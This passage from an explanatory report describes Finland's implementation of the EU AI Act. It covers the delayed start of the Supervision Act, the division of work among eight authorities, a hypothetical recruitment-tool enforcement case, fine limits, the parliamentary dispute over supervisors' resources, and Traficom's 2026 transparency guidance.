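By then the ministry did not know when its law would take effect. Lasse Laitinen, who had served in the working group's secretariat, set out the stages of the bill in slides for a meeting on 18 September (Laitinen, 2025) and ended with the question "Laki voimaan milloin?" (When will the law take effect?).

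The Commerce Committee chose 1 January so that the law would fit with related legislation taking effect at the same time. The new Finnish Supervisory Agency opened that day, and several other changes to the act on enforcing fines also took effect. The choice added little delay, because Parliament had passed the law only 20 days earlier and it was officially published on 29 December.

Other member states were late too. Most of Hungary's implementing law took effect on 1 December 2025, according to CADE's *Hungary's AI implementation law enters into force*. The law firm Roschier reported that Sweden was still preparing its law in mid-January 2026.

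### What the gap meant in law

From 2 August to 31 December 2025, companies in Finland had duties under the AI Act that no Finnish authority had clear powers to enforce. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted in August that the Act does not clearly let regulators impose its penalties where a country has no rules of its own. Many of the Act's investigative powers were also not due to apply until August 2026.

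The gap mattered most for the prohibited practices. If a company scraped faces from the internet throughout October 2025 to build a recognition database, it broke Article 5, but under section 29 of the Supervision Act the sanctions board cannot fine it for anything it did before 1 January 2026. The board can fine it for any scraping it did from that date on. The data protection ombudsman could still have acted in October under data protection law, which did not depend on the new act.

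The AI Act's bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the bill already contained the clause protecting conduct from before the law took effect. Even if the law had started on 2 August as planned, breaches from the previous six months would have escaped fines under it. The delay extended that period to eleven months.

The five-month delay had little other effect on companies, because the transparency and high-risk duties did not yet apply and the Commission supervises general-purpose models. But a Finnish testing company that wanted approval to assess high-risk systems had to wait until January for Finland to name the authorities that could grant it.

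## Who supervises and fines, and the dispute over staff

Since 1 January 2026, eight authorities have supervised AI systems in Finland. Wille Rydman had announced ten in May 2025, but the number fell to eight because the new Finnish Supervisory Agency took over the AI duties of three of them: the occupational safety authority, the regional state agency for Southwest Finland, and Valvira.

Parliament divided the work as follows in the text it passed on 12 December 2025, Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 162/2025 vp* (2025).

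| Authority | High-risk AI in products | Sensitive uses and other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection ombudsman | – | All prohibited practices; biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes; credit scoring outside financial supervision |
| Traficom | Pleasure craft, radio equipment | Road traffic and critical digital infrastructure; transparency duties, except for high-risk systems; single point of contact |
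| Tukes (product safety) | Lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, equipment for explosive atmospheres; machinery and protective equipment for consumers; toys outside Customs' share | Water supply; the part of gas supply that the Energy Authority does not cover |
| Customs | Its share of toys under existing product law | – |
| Finnish Supervisory Agency | Cableways; machinery and protective equipment for work | Public benefits and services; emergency calls and dispatch |
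| Fimea (medicines) | Medical devices, including diagnostic tests | – |
| Energy Authority | – | Electricity and heating; gas network operators |
| Financial Supervisory Authority | – | Life and health insurance; credit scoring by financial firms; benefits from unemployment funds, insurers and pension institutions |

The division of supervision mostly follows older product and financial supervision, so two similar systems can have different supervisors. If a robot lawnmower for private gardens contains high-risk AI, Tukes supervises it, while the Finnish Supervisory Agency supervises an industrial robot.

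The ombudsman has the largest share of the sensitive work: every prohibited practice, six of the eight areas in Annex III and part of a seventh. The office must also assess biometric systems before police, immigration or asylum authorities start using them. An outside testing body does this for other customers. The AI Act requires the ombudsman to do both jobs, even though the office will later supervise systems it has approved.

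Traficom coordinates the other supervisors but cannot give them orders. It reports Finland's fines to the Commission and is entitled to the information it needs from the supervisors and the sanctions board, even if it is confidential. The Supervision Act gives it no power to overrule another authority's reading of the rules, so if Tukes and the ombudsman interpret the same article differently, Traficom can only try to get them to agree.

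The ombudsman's office has described a larger system. According to MLex's summary, the office's January 2026 statement referred to 15 regulators. That figure probably includes bodies with other roles, such as the ministries that approve testing organisations and the authorities that protect fundamental rights.

### A recruitment tool, from investigation to appeal

Suppose a Finnish company sells software for ranking job applicants in 2028 but doesn't include the instructions for use that the AI Act requires. The Act's high-risk rules will cover recruitment tools by then, as they apply from 2 December 2027.

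Employment is one of the ombudsman's areas, so the ombudsman investigates, using the powers that Finland's general market surveillance law gives to product supervisors. The company must hand over the information that shows whether its tool meets the requirements. If it refuses or gives false or incomplete answers, it risks a fine for that alone, which only the sanctions board can impose. The ombudsman does not need the board to order the company to correct the tool or stop selling it, or to add a conditional fine, which the company pays only if it disobeys.

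To punish the company for the original breach, the ombudsman must also propose a fine to the board. According to the official text, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta* (2025), the board can fine a provider only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The board can raise, lower or drop the proposed fine, and must consider how serious the breach and its consequences were and how long the breach lasted.

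The board cannot impose a fine if the breach is minor or the fine would be clearly unreasonable. It also cannot fine a company that is a suspect in a criminal case over the same act or has received a final judgment for it. Its power to fine expires five years after the breach ends.

The board has nine members, each with a deputy. Traficom appoints the chair and the ombudsman appoints the vice-chair. The Finnish Supervisory Agency appoints three members, probably one for each of the authorities it replaced. Tukes, Fimea, the Energy Authority and the Financial Supervisory Authority appoint one member each. Customs is also a supervisor but appoints no one. The Government and Parliament have no part in choosing the members. Members serve for three years and must be public officials familiar with AI systems and the law on them. The chair and vice-chair also need enough legal expertise for the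 job.

The board can decide the recruitment case only if three conditions hold:

- the chair or vice-chair is present;
- the ombudsman's own member or deputy is present, because the ombudsman proposed the fine;
- at least half of the remaining members are present.

The majority decides, and if the votes are equal the company gets the milder outcome.

The second condition ensures that someone who knows the field takes part in the decision. It also means that the authority accusing the company has a representative among those who judge it. The act requires members to be independent and impartial, but they all come from the supervisors, and a company that loses may well complain about this.

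A company can appeal the board's fines to an administrative court, and then to the Supreme Administrative Court if that court grants leave. To challenge an order from the ombudsman to correct an AI tool, the company must appeal separately under the market surveillance law.

Employers who use the tool must also monitor how it works and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A private recruitment agency that deletes the logs early risks a fine, but the board cannot fine a city for doing the same because public authorities are exempt. The exemption covers the state, municipalities, the wellbeing services counties that run health care, independent public institutions such as Kela, the President's office, and the Lutheran and Orthodox churches.

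This is a large gap in practice because police, immigration officials and benefit offices are the main users of several kinds of high-risk system. A supervisor can still order a public authority to correct a system or stop using it, and the board can fine the company that supplied it.

### How high a fine can go

The Supervision Act repeats the AI Act's three maximum fines. For each, the higher figure is the limit for a large firm and the lower one for a small or medium-sized firm. The last two columns show the limits for a large firm with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion in the previous financial year and a small one with €2 million.

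| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Limit for the large firm | Limit for the small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% | €70 million | €140,000 |
| Most other duties, including transparency | €15 million | 3% | €30 million | €60,000 |
| False, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% | €10 million | €20,000 |

The missing instructions in the recruitment case fall in the second row. If the small firm sold the tool, the board could fine it at most €60,000, even if the ombudsman proposed more.

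The rule protects small firms well, but the maximum fine rises sharply once a firm no longer counts as small or medium-sized. The act uses the Commission's definition of such firms, which generally means fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than €50 million. A firm with 240 employees and a turnover of €50 million faces at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. If it grows to 260 employees and loses its medium-sized status, the limit under the Finnish text of 2025 rises to €35 million, even with the same turnover. The board's duty to keep fines proportionate should reduce the difference in practice.

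### What the authorities said they needed

The ministry asked the future supervisors how much the new work would cost. Their answers appear in the Transport and Communications Committee's opinion on the bill, *Valiokunnan lausunto LiVL 8/2025 vp* (2025). Together they estimated 44.5 person-years (a person-year is one full-time employee's work for a year) and about €825,000 in other costs, or roughly €4.8 million a year in total once supervision is fully running. They also expected a one-time cost of about €1.9 million to build up capacity.

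Traficom estimated that it needed 14 permanent person-years, mainly for serving as single point of contact, for market surveillance, for the transparency duties and for running the sanctions board.

The Government offered no new money for the first phase.

The estimates warrant some caution because they came from the agencies that stood to receive the money, and nobody knew how many AI systems in Finland the rules would cover. The committee also noted considerable uncertainty in them.

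Traficom's complaint is easier to check, because it also concerned cuts the Government had already planned. The spending limits for 2026–2029 cut about €14 million a year from the agency's operating costs, or 14% of the part funded by the state budget. This is nearly three times the estimated yearly cost of all AI supervision in Finland. Traficom had also taken on other new duties requiring tens of person-years, by widening the jobs of existing staff and replacing people who left. The Government had agreed on further savings in its mid-term review but had not yet decided how much of them would come from Traficom.

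### Two committees ask for resources

The Transport and Communications Committee gave its opinion on 28 May 2025, two weeks after the referral debate. Members of three governing parties took part in the decision, and nobody attached a dissent. The committee wrote that Traficom would need more resources to recruit and keep people who understand both the technology and the law. Witnesses had told it that without those resources, even basic advice to companies was at risk.

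The committee also heard that Traficom could no longer carry out its cybersecurity duties at the required level, and that this might seriously threaten national security. The committee expected the sandbox in the second-phase bill to add to the agency's needs.

The Education and Culture Committee made a similar request in its opinion, SiVL 7/2025. According to the Commerce Committee's report (Talousvaliokunta, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 18/2025 vp*, 2025), both committees wanted Parliament to secure adequate resources for supervision. They also wanted enough official guidance for the companies that make and use AI systems.

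Rydman had already answered this kind of criticism in the referral debate. According to the parliamentary record, he said that the authorities would manage with their existing resources for now, but that later phases might well require more. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri had just attacked the policy behind that answer as senseless. She had read that a ministerial committee had decided against any extra money for administrative work arising from EU law.

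The bill's more technical reason for waiting was that most supervision would not start until August 2026 or August 2027, and only practical experience would show how much work it involved. The Commerce Committee's majority accepted this. It reported that the future supervisors considered extra resources essential, and it agreed with an expert that such spending should count as an investment in Finland's AI capability. But it did not ask the Government to provide the money. It wanted the authorities' needs assessed as part of monitoring how supervision works, and noted that Finland must report to the Commission every two years on whether its authorities have enough staff and funds.

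The Government's argument holds for inspections and fines, because nobody could predict in 2025 how many there would be. It is weaker for advice, which companies need before the rules apply to them. By the time the authorities have experience of enforcement, the companies that most needed help will have already prepared without it.

### The reservation and the vote

Kumpula-Natri and four other members made this point in a reservation to the Commerce Committee's report. The others were her fellow Social Democrats Timo Harakka and Lotta Hamari, Oras Tynkkynen of the Greens and Johannes Yrttiaho of the Left Alliance. The two Centre Party members, also in opposition, did not sign it.

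The five called the Government's approach short-sighted and irresponsible. They feared that small and medium-sized companies would not get the advice promised in the AI Act, and that this would slow innovation and the creation of new firms. They also said Traficom expected to spend €150,000 to €200,000 on testing each AI model it inspects. At that price, all the authorities' combined estimate of €825,000 for non-staff costs would pay for four or five inspections a year.

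The majority mentioned the two-yearly report to the Commission but set no date for assessing the authorities' needs. The reservation's claim that the majority postponed any assessment until two years after supervision begins is therefore overstated.

The signatories proposed rewriting two paragraphs of the committee's reasoning to call for adequate resources and mention Traficom's immediate need for 14 person-years. They proposed no changes to the laws and no sum of money.

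Hanna Holopainen of the Greens brought the proposal to the full Parliament on 10 December 2025, and the Social Democrat Lauri Lyly seconded it. In the debate, recorded in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 125/2025 rd* (2025), Holopainen asked how Parliament could put Traficom in such an impossible position, with new duties and a budget cut at the same time, and nobody from the governing parties replied.

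Two days later, members voted 113 to 48 for the committee's text over Holopainen's, with 38 absent, according to the minutes, Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 128/2025 vp* (2025). The vote measured support for the wording on resources and is limited evidence of support for the Supervision Act itself, which Parliament had just approved. Holopainen's text would not have funded any inspectors even if it had won, because Parliament decides on money in the state budget.

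### The first year

The Digital Omnibus changed the dispute in 2026 by postponing the high-risk rules, which gave most of the eight supervisors more time before their main duties begin. The €4.8 million estimate assumed full operation, so much of that money will now be needed later. Traficom gained less from the delay because it had to coordinate the other supervisors from January, and the transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 as planned.

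On 5 March the Financial Supervisory Authority briefed the firms it supervises on the AI Act. Its slides, Finanssivalvonta (2026), covered the Act's purpose, scope and risk categories, with a chart of which authority supervises each category.

Traficom published guidance on the transparency duties on 20 August, 18 days after they took effect. By then the rules had raised many questions among companies, according to Traficom's *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026). The agency advised organisations to list the services and content in which they use AI, work out which duties apply to each, and add the necessary notices and labels. A deepfake that could pass for a real recording needs a label, but an image too unrealistic to mislead anyone does not. Traficom recommended the Commission's guidelines, code of practice and icons, but companies may choose their own labels if these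 meet the legal requirements.

Traficom also invited the public to report content without the proper labels. It suggested that people first check whether the content could give a false impression of a real person or event and, if necessary, ask whoever published it how they made it. These reports could bring in many cases with little effort, but officials still have to go through them, and the agency cannot control how many arrive.

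Jenni Koskinen, the Traficom director responsible for this work, gave evidence to the Commerce Committee in 2025. In an interview in Demokraatti's *EU sääntelee jatkossa myös poliitikkojen tuottamaa tekoälysisältöä* (2026), Koskinen said that the agency's first aim was to advise companies and content producers and let them correct their mistakes. The duties mostly do not apply to private individuals, but they cover what influencers and politicians publish on social media as part of their work.

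This approach fits Rydman's promise to Parliament that guidance would come before enforcement. It also suits an agency short of staff, if advising a company takes less work than building a case against it. Traficom has had more to supervise since the interview, because on 2 December 2026 the duty to mark AI-generated output also began to apply to systems that were on the market before August.
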